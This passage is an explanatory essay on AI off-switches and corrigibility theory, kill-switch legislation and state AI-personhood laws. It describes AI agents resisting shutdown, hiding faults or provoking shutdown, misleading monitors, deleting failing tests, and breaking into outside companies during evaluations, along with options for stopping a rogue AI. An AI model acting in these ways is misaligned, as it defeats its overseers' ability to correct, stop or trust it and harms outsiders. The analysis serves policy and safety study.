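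Whether the robot defers depends on its own confidence as well as the human's competence. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 0.99 instead of 0.9, acting gives 9.7 and deferring gives 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. Deferring is then better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the robot is completely certain, any human error is a reason to bypass the human.

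Sometimes an AI system is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The danger is a system that wrongly judges adults to be as unreliable as the toddler, or overestimates how much it knows.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Strengthening its incentive to wait reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from. Developers under commercial pressure therefore have some reason to build systems that are less uncertain about what people want.

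Later work has mostly narrowed the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to other kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that the robot must have well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and must model the human as a reasonably rational guide to that objective. It also cites earlier research in which an agent that had inferred people's real preferences could serve them better than one that followed their literal instructions, so obeying people and serving them well can conflict even when the machine has no harmful aim.

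Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified another weakness in their own game, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide whether it should have stopped.

The game also differs from present-day models in practice, because no developer can directly set a language model's confidence about human wishes to a value such as 0.9. The game is more useful for describing what a good design would have to achieve than for predicting how a current model will behave.

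### Rewarding and penalising shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what reward would make an agent accept correction. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Besides stopping on command, a corrigible system doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and creates only agents that are also corrigible.

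They doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would be uncertain about which drug to use and willing to learn, but not uncertain about the instruction, which was the actual mistake, so it would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

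A more direct approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right size for the reward is hard to choose. In another invented example, an agent earns 10 points for finishing its work, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button first. The agent can give up 1 point either to hide a fault, so that nobody presses the button, or to misbehave so alarmingly that somebody certainly will.

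| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the fault | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | **19** |

If pressing the button brings the agent no reward, or a penalty, the agent does best by hiding the fault, but if the reward is large, it does best by causing someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results and noted that the second could be dangerous, since an agent might deliberately cause harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button.

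A reward of exactly 10 points makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to spend points on interfering. But if the work turns out to be worth 16 points while the reward stays at 10, hiding the fault again scores higher, at 15 points to 14.8. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a button that breaks.

Programmers could penalise interference directly. Soares and colleagues thought this generally unsatisfactory, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers and would have reason to look for methods the penalty's definition of deception had missed. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent that never had the incentive, but none of the formulas they examined met all their conditions.

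*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's own goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire. The paper argues that the risk of the agent manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. This argument is most convincing when the agent can reach its own off-button, because an agent that can't reach it still has a reason to make people press it.

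### Noticing the danger and giving the order

Even an AI system that always obeyed shutdown commands would keep running if nobody gave one. In a 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

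The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting from normal operation. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. The 2026 break-ins are hard to place on this scale because most of the agents were taking tests, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into real companies.

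*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND that simulated the decision. Participants played senior US security officials advising the president. About a third of the 50 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks.

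The players could not settle on a response before they knew what was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI was acting alone, and they couldn't do both. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the others running, but they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do this. The government would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the systems, some of them abroad.

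Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such products, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Anyone who gained control of the switches could cause the disruption they were meant to prevent. RAND's scenario assumed that a rogue AI was already loose, so the exercises are not evidence of how likely that is, but they are better evidence of what officials would find missing if it happened.

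Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. A Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. These would act without waiting for a hesitant official to decide, and companies could install them now with fairly little political resistance.

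If an AI is actively working against its operators, Gruetzemacher thinks officials need to be able to authorise stronger measures step by step and keep them in place until they have removed the threat. If they restore the network too early, dormant copies could start up again.

### When too much depends on the model

An official could be reluctant to order an AI switched off, even when the danger is clear, if hospitals, firms and electricity grids depend on it. A hospital might start by using a model to write up doctors' notes, then use it to check prescriptions, and then to decide which patients a doctor sees first. In the first year, staff can go back to paper for a day. Ten years later, many of them may never have worked without the model, and the hospital may have too few staff to manage without it.

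No single step in this process looks like losing control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to set their own course. If people depend on AI so heavily that they can't collectively decide to switch it off, Gruetzemacher counts that as a form of accidental loss of control.

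Suppose an official must decide whether to halt a widely used model, which would cost $2 billion in cancelled operations, stalled payments and lost work. The official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an alarm is real and the model will do $20 billion of damage. Halting it would avoid an expected $1 billion of harm at twice that cost, so the official leaves it running. If good backups cut the cost of a halt to $500 million, the same alarm would justify stopping the model. Gruetzemacher argues for investing in resilience on these grounds, because decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable.

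In the off-switch game, dependence can also make the switch useless without giving the robot a reason to disable it. Suppose the human never blocks a good action but, because stopping the robot is so disruptive, lets a bad one through with probability *m*. In the original example, deferring to the human is then worth 9 − 2*m*. If the human never presses the switch, *m* is 1 and deferring is worth 7, the same as acting alone. A model could therefore pass every test of whether it resists shutdown even though people depend on it too much to stop it.

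Backups have to be independent to be much use. A second model from another company won't help if the emergency requires closing the data centre that runs both. Manual procedures work only while enough people can still carry them out, so a hospital would benefit from occasionally running a ward without the model for a shift, much as it tests its generators. Power grids are a harder case because cutting the power is one of the ways to stop an AI. Gruetzemacher lists this among the most extreme measures and warns that it could affect life-support equipment on a huge scale.

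### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model only in data centres it owns or rents can, with preparation, stop every copy it controls. Once a model has spread beyond those data centres, the remaining options are poor. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice against an AI already spread around the world.

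The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Metal-clad buildings without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded targets. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

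Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but disrupt essential services everywhere, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. The last option, releasing another AI to hunt the first, is speculative and could create a second system that nobody controls. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be more practical against an AI that had not spread so far.

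An AI model can spread without escaping if its developer publishes the weights, because thousands of people may then copy them. The developer can delete the original and stop its own service, but it has no connection to the other copies and may not know who has them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Semafor reports that a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would create a legal duty to be able to shut down a model at short notice. Such a duty can work only for copies the developer controls.

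That independence can also help in an emergency. No developer could switch off the downloaded model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack.

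## Kill-switch bills in California and the US Congress

California's legislators faced the problem of downloadable copies in 2024, when they tried to make AI companies keep a working off switch. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations (the main threshold in Biden's executive order). Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

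A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer also had to write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider that doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. A lawmaker thinking only of HAL would probably not have considered training or infrastructure. Including training was sensible, since OpenAI's agents began misusing an internal system in May 2026 while still in training.

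### Downloadable models and the veto

Much of the argument was about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Critics feared that an early version of the bill would make developers responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. Wiener amended the bill to make clear that it covered only what the developer controlled, but the worry persisted. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if it came with a kill switch, although the amended bill gave developers no power over downloaded copies.

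The critics' argument about liability was stronger. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of disaster, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage to infrastructure. People who modified a downloaded model would have counted as developers only if they spent more than $10 million on it, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. The original developer could therefore have been liable for a modified model that it could not correct or stop. Supporters of the bill could reply that a developer who can't recall a model has more reason to test it before publishing.

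SB 1047 also put duties on companies that rent out computing power. If a customer was using enough of it to train a model of the size the bill covered, the provider had to be able to shut down whatever that customer was running. In principle this could have stopped a copy that had escaped its developer, because the copy would need somebody's hardware, but the threshold was far too high. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example could run on 16 accelerators. If each did a million billion calculations a second, they would need about 200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 calculations, so the bill would not have required the provider to be able to shut the model down.

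Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. He said that selecting by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He did not single out the shutdown duty in his veto message. His objections are reasonable for a general safety law, but size is a fairly sensible test for a shutdown duty. Nobody can recall a small model once thousands of people have it on their laptops, while the largest models mostly run in data centres where somebody can stop them.

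Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or injury, so developers would not have had to report the 2026 break-ins as loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also has no shutdown requirement. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

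### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The idea returned in Congress on 23 July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Its sponsors were two members of the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California who had also co-sponsored the 2023 bill on nuclear launches, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas.

Their announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), justifies the bill by citing the attack on Hugging Face and a June episode in which the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Neither the announcement nor the bill mentions a film. The closest the announcement comes to one is the word "rogue" and Lieu's warning that AI systems can "resist human intervention".

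The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. This may explain why the draft fits the incident so badly.

The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
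- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition could exempt the newest and least familiar models, depending on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular model, a model first released in May 2026 would be exempt because the company earned nothing from it in 2025. If it means the company's AI systems in general, new models would not be exempt for this reason. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revisit the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could settle the point by rule.

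A company that meets the conditions would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less serious risks, such as slowing the model's output, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving a customer that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. For example, if a model's web-browsing tool were being misused, a company could disable the tool while hospitals kept using their note-taking software.

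These milder measures make a shutdown easier to order when much depends on the model. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider them, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It also doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text by the advocacy group ControlAI, states that the bill would require testing before deployment, but the July draft contains no such requirement.

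### The government's order

Homeland Security would not get a button of its own. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a company to act if a "covered incident" had occurred. The response would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out "as soon as practicable". It would then have to:

1. preserve the model's weights and operating records;
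2. tell operators and users about the order, as far as practicable;
3. confirm to the Secretary that it had complied.

The Secretary would check the company's work by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Preserving the weights is a good idea because investigators can't rerun a deleted model to find out why it misbehaved. Anthropic learned a good deal about its own incidents by replaying them.

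A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. A wrongly ordered shutdown could easily last a week before anyone outside the department looked at it.

The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine is about 15 per cent of daily revenue. If most of that revenue came from one model, paying the fine would be cheaper than switching the model off. The government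 would then have to rely on the bill's other remedy, which is for the Attorney General to ask a court to intervene.

The bill's leniency about technical faults could cause more trouble. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Such grace periods are normal in regulation and useful for problems like a missing form. But read literally, this one would also excuse a kill switch that failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within 30 days. A required drill would reveal the fault earlier.

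### A definition without feelings

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system that, outside testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The examples are disobeying instructions where the stakes are high, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition does not require sentience, anger or suffering, so HAL and AM would both qualify whether or not they felt anything.

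A separate part of the definition of a covered incident does mention a system concealing its "intention" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The word doesn't have to imply an inner life, because investigators can compare a model's recorded plans with its reports to its monitors. But they would have trouble when the recorded reasoning is sincere but wrong, as when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led a monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

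Because the definition depends on goals rather than damage, it could cover an incident before anyone gets hurt. A system that accessed its own weights without permission would meet the definition even if it never copied them. SB 53 has a much higher threshold because it requires death or injury.

The federal definition, by contrast, may be too broad. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software, and the agent deletes the test that the software keeps failing. The agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, and the company would have 15 days to report it. If this happened thousands of times a week, the reports could make serious cases hard to find. The Secretary could limit reporting to incidents in which a system got around a security control, affected outsiders or interfered with its own oversight.

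### Three difficult cases

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. A company's lawyer could reply that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" and that the agents were still taking a structured test when they broke in. MacKenzie, who supports the bill, makes the company's argument easier in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* by describing the models as breaking out "during internal evaluations".

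Some exclusion is reasonable, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it and would do so less if every success had to be reported to the government. SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers to get around controls handles this better, by excluding only tests designed to elicit that behaviour. Congress could also end the exclusion as soon as a model affects any person or system outside the test.

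The Medicare breach would raise the same dispute, since OpenAI found it in a review of evaluation and training runs, though the agent's task was ordinary research. If the Act had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to Homeland Security by 27 August, 15 days after recording it and two weeks before emailing Australia. But the Act does not require anyone to tell the victim, so the Australian government would still have depended on OpenAI or the US government to inform it.

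An AI agent or a thief might copy a model's weights to 16 rented accelerators in another country. If the model did it, the unauthorised access could count as a loss-of-control scenario, and Homeland Security could order the developer to stop every copy on its own machines. That order would not affect the copy abroad. The company that owns the rented accelerators could switch them off, but the bill, unlike SB 1047, gives no duties to firms that only rent out hardware. To stop the copy, the government would need the provider's voluntary help, some other legal power, or cooperation from a foreign government.

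The federal draft could require the impossible of companies that publish their model weights. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology and to shut that technology down. SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer", but the federal draft has no such limit. A company that runs a chatbot and also publishes the weights behind it could shut down the chatbot but not the copies that others run. If the rules applied the duty literally, the company could comply only by not publishing the weights.

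When revising the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available, and could exempt published copies. Companies could then meet the duty, but there would be no means of stopping those copies. Congress would do better to decide openly whether to restrict the publication of the most dangerous models than to settle the question through a clause on shutdown. A company that offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt altogether, even if people could do as much damage with that model as with a commercial one.

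### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. Lieu's office says the department acted because of the models' advanced hacking abilities. Lawfare gives the dates of the withdrawal and return in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

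Three of the four requirements for a shutdown were easy to meet here: officials had noticed a danger, they had authority they were willing to use, and the models did not resist. The fourth, reaching every copy, was also easy for the copies customers used, because Anthropic ran the models in data centres and had not published the weights. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't by itself stop a company's own staff or agents from running it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running internally, so this kind of withdrawal might not have affected them. The Kill Switch Act improves on this by listing stopping inference separately from cutting off users.

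Export controls were an awkward tool for the purpose. They exist mainly to control which foreigners may receive which goods and technology, not to manage accidents, and Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the usual court review. The Kill Switch Act would provide for a graduated response and a report to Congress, and would give companies a route to court. These protections are the best argument for a statute even if officials can already force a model offline.

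However, the bill would probably not have authorised the June withdrawal. Homeland Security could act only after a covered incident, and a model's having a dangerous ability does not count as one. A criminal's use of a model to attack a bank might not meet the loss-of-control definition either, because the model would be doing what its user wanted. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the order as a power over models "the government deems too dangerous", which is a broader power than the July draft gives.

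Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both events. Under the July draft, one falls outside the emergency power and the other arguably falls within the testing exclusion. The sponsors could fix the latter by narrowing the exclusion. Whether to extend the emergency power is a political choice, because letting officials withdraw a model for what it might do is close to requiring a licence. Lawfare's article describes the government's current arrangements as a licensing system in practice.

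### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a vote but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

Kennedy told the Senate that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would need a kill switch. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), an Anadolu report that relies on The Hill, he said the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. In the worst case, he said, a model might get beyond effective human control.

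That report quotes neither senator mentioning a film. Headline writers added the film references. The full title of Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) includes "'Terminator' fears", and Lower (2026), writing for the conservative site RedState, used the same word in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*. Kennedy's own headline, which Targeted News Service carried, has "emergency kill switch" instead. The headlines are not evidence of why Kennedy wrote the bill.

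The bills and laws differ a good deal in who would press the switch.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop a model | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers, and computing providers for their largest customers | The developer or provider | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No such duty | Not addressed | Signed, 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | The company, or Homeland Security by order | Introduced, July 2026 |
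| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | The company | Blocked, September 2026 |
| Export controls, June 2026 | No such duty | The Commerce Department | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |

Letting the company decide when to shut down a model prevents a government from doing so for political reasons, but the company loses money if it shuts the model down. Neither federal approach does much about a company that, like OpenAI in July, fails to notice what its agents are doing. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but does not require monitoring.

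### Objections and replies

Paul asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". This is a fair question about a bill that covers advanced AI in general. The House bill would not require a kill switch from doctors or most medical software companies, because they don't earn $500 million from an advanced AI system. A very large supplier of hospital software might have to build one, because the bill includes products built on a covered model. A shutdown would affect every hospital using the model, whoever had the legal duty.

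He also objected to the procedure, telling reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause further delay. Both had a point. A hearing with engineers would expose the kind of problems found in the House draft, and unanimous consent would have skipped that hearing. But Congress had already had time to hold hearings. Fox News points out that Senator Chuck Schumer was meeting technology executives to plan AI legislation three years earlier, and that Congress has added no guardrails to AI development since.

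Security specialists and some players in RAND's exercises have a different concern, that a system able to stop every copy of a widely used model would attract attackers. An attacker who stole the right credentials could shut down services in thousands of businesses at once. Someone might also send a company a forged government order. Under the House bill, an attacker could try to provoke a real order by tricking an agent into tampering with its monitoring, which would count as a covered incident.

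Companies that host models can already cut off their users, but a legal duty could make this weakness worse by encouraging a single shutdown command that reaches everything. A company could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, keeping the controls separate from the systems that agents use, and confirming government orders through a separate channel. Using milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model by half, would also limit the harm an intruder could do. The July draft requires none of these protections, although the department could add them to its rules.

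The bill's supporters mostly make a broader argument. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and predicted that companies with good controls would win customers. If Beall is right, companies have a commercial reason to build these controls without a law. A law is easier to justify by the harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who have no contract with the developer and can't choose a safer one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came closer to this argument when he said that no law guarantees a company can stop a system that malfunctions or gets out of control.

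Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows strong support for the principle, but it doesn't show whether voters would accept a week without their bank's AI system or a ban on publishing certain model weights.

Neither bill had good prospects in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's kill-switch bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act.

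By early December 2026 neither kill-switch bill had become law. If Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, both will expire and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

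## Laws that declare AI not sentient

The third film idea, the machine with feelings, has come up mainly in state legislatures. Since 2022 lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood (having rights and duties under the law), declare that AI isn't sentient or conscious, or both, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). By September 2026 four states had enacted such laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

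All four laws concern personhood. Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI not sentient, but none had passed, so no state had yet enacted such a declaration.

### Laws aimed at rivers and animals

Representative Tammy Nichols, the Republican who sponsored Idaho's 2022 law, was thinking mostly about farms and natural resources. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reconstructs the hearings, where she told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared legal rights for farm animals. Environmental groups elsewhere were seeking personhood for rivers and lakes. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have included people and companies. She changed "animals" to "nonhuman animals" and revised the bill so that it did not affect companies.

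Nichols agreed that nobody was seeking such rights in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". She told a House committee that a brothel planned in Texas had been preparing to give its robot workers employment rights. Liebman calls this kind of example apocryphal. James Patrick said in support of the bill on the Senate floor, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists 11 kinds of thing, including AI and weather, that no governmental entity may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in." The ban applies to courts and denies these things the rights and duties of a company as well as those of a human being, so it rules out even the limited status that the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017.

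Walt Brooks, the Utah sponsor, said the bill identifies personhood with human beings, "and that's it". But companies are still legal persons in Utah. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, questioned both sponsors and concluded that they use human genetics as the test of personhood and treat companies as an exception without explaining why.

North Dakota's law is weaker than early reports suggested. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) called it a ban on personhood for AI, but Liebman notes that legislators had removed the prohibition from the bill and left a general definition of "person" for interpreting state law. Tennessee also used definitions. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026) gives the bill's wording as introduced, and LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB0849* dates the law to 28 April 2026.

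| State | Main wording on AI | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | "shall not be granted personhood" | Law, 2022; House 50–17, Senate 30–5 |
| North Dakota | A general definition of "person" | Law, 2023 |
| Utah | No government body may grant or recognise personhood | Law, 2024; House 58–11, Senate 19–6 |
| Tennessee | As introduced, excludes AI and "any type of machine" from "person" and "life" | Law, 2026; Senate 26–6 |
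| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | Passed the House 94–2, March 2026 |
| Ohio | "nonsentient entities for all purposes" | Three committee hearings, October–November 2025 |
| Missouri | "nonsentient entities" | Committee approved it 10–0, 2026 |

### Ohio, Missouri and the question of blame

Ohio's bill covers much more than Idaho's single paragraph. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would bar anyone from considering an AI system to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". It would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager. AI systems could not own property, including bank accounts and patents.

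Most of the remaining text covers liability for damage. The owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI would be responsible for harm. Developers could be liable for defects, and any attempt to hold the AI itself liable would be void. A company could not escape liability merely by labelling its system "aligned".

Claggett gave religious and legal reasons for the proposal. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that he appealed to *imago dei*, the belief that God made humans in his own image, and said AI would "forever and always be non-sentient". He also wanted courts to establish that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The marriage clause, which the comedian Stephen Colbert mocked on television, has a practical purpose, since a spouse may get to make medical or financial decisions for a partner.

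The witnesses mostly talked about blame. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* (2025) lists six witnesses across three hearings, including Claggett. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI later supported the federal kill-switch bill, said HB 469 would stop a company from deploying an AI system and then blaming its "agent" for the damage. The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025) reported that John Crisp, who runs an AI firm in Toledo, called AI "not a moral actor" in his testimony. He asked for audit trails showing which human made each decision and when.

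TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposed the bill. It argued that existing product liability law already covered defective design and that new rules would only add uncertainty. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University disagreed about existing law, because product liability generally doesn't cover software. But he and TechNet agreed that the bill defined AI too broadly. Scott pointed out that the definition would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

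The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* has many of the same clauses. Although its title includes the word "responsibility", the bill would also spare negligent developers criminal liability and punitive damages if they had followed its standards. Written submissions, collected in the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2026), mostly praised the bill for protecting human dignity and keeping people accountable. One supporter wrote that they had never heard of a company making an AI system an administrator and had mostly heard about layoffs. An opponent argued that courts, not legislators, should decide who is at fault in a particular case.

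SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Representative Cody Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, compared AI to a hammer and wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto it. The idea also appeals to Democrats. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes Representative Adrielle Camuel's plan to confirm that AI is not a person and can't be used to avoid criminal liability.

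### Nobody mentioned revenge

No sponsor or witness spoke of a machine that resents people or wants revenge in the accounts reviewed here, which are Liebman's history of the Idaho and Utah hearings, Missouri's hearing summary and written testimony, and press reports from Ohio, Oklahoma, North Dakota and Kentucky. Reporters and scholars choose what to quote, so a recording may contain a stray remark that they left out. But if revenge had been an important argument for the bills, at least one of these accounts should have mentioned it.

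The sponsors feared what people might do with AI, or with the idea of AI rights. Kalantry quotes Nichols as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences", which is a worry about status. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reports that North Dakota Representative Cole Christensen claimed groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress" and strip the courts of authority.

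Writers supplied the film references. SAN's article quotes a line from *I, Robot* (2004) telling a robot that it is "just a machine", and Kalantry mentions the replicants of *Blade Runner*. Liebman cites *R.U.R.* for Helena, who wants to "liberate the Robots". She is more relevant to these bills than Radius, the Robot who wants to be master over people, because the legislators were trying to prevent a campaign for machine rights and hardly discussed a machine revolt.

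### Sentience, goals and hostility

Films tend to combine sentience, the pursuit of goals and hostility, which can occur separately. A system pursues a goal if it selects actions that bring about some result and tries other actions when something gets in the way. It is hostile if it seeks to harm people, rather than harming them as a side effect of seeking something else.

| Sentient? | Pursues goals? | Hostile? | Example |
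|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A spellchecker |
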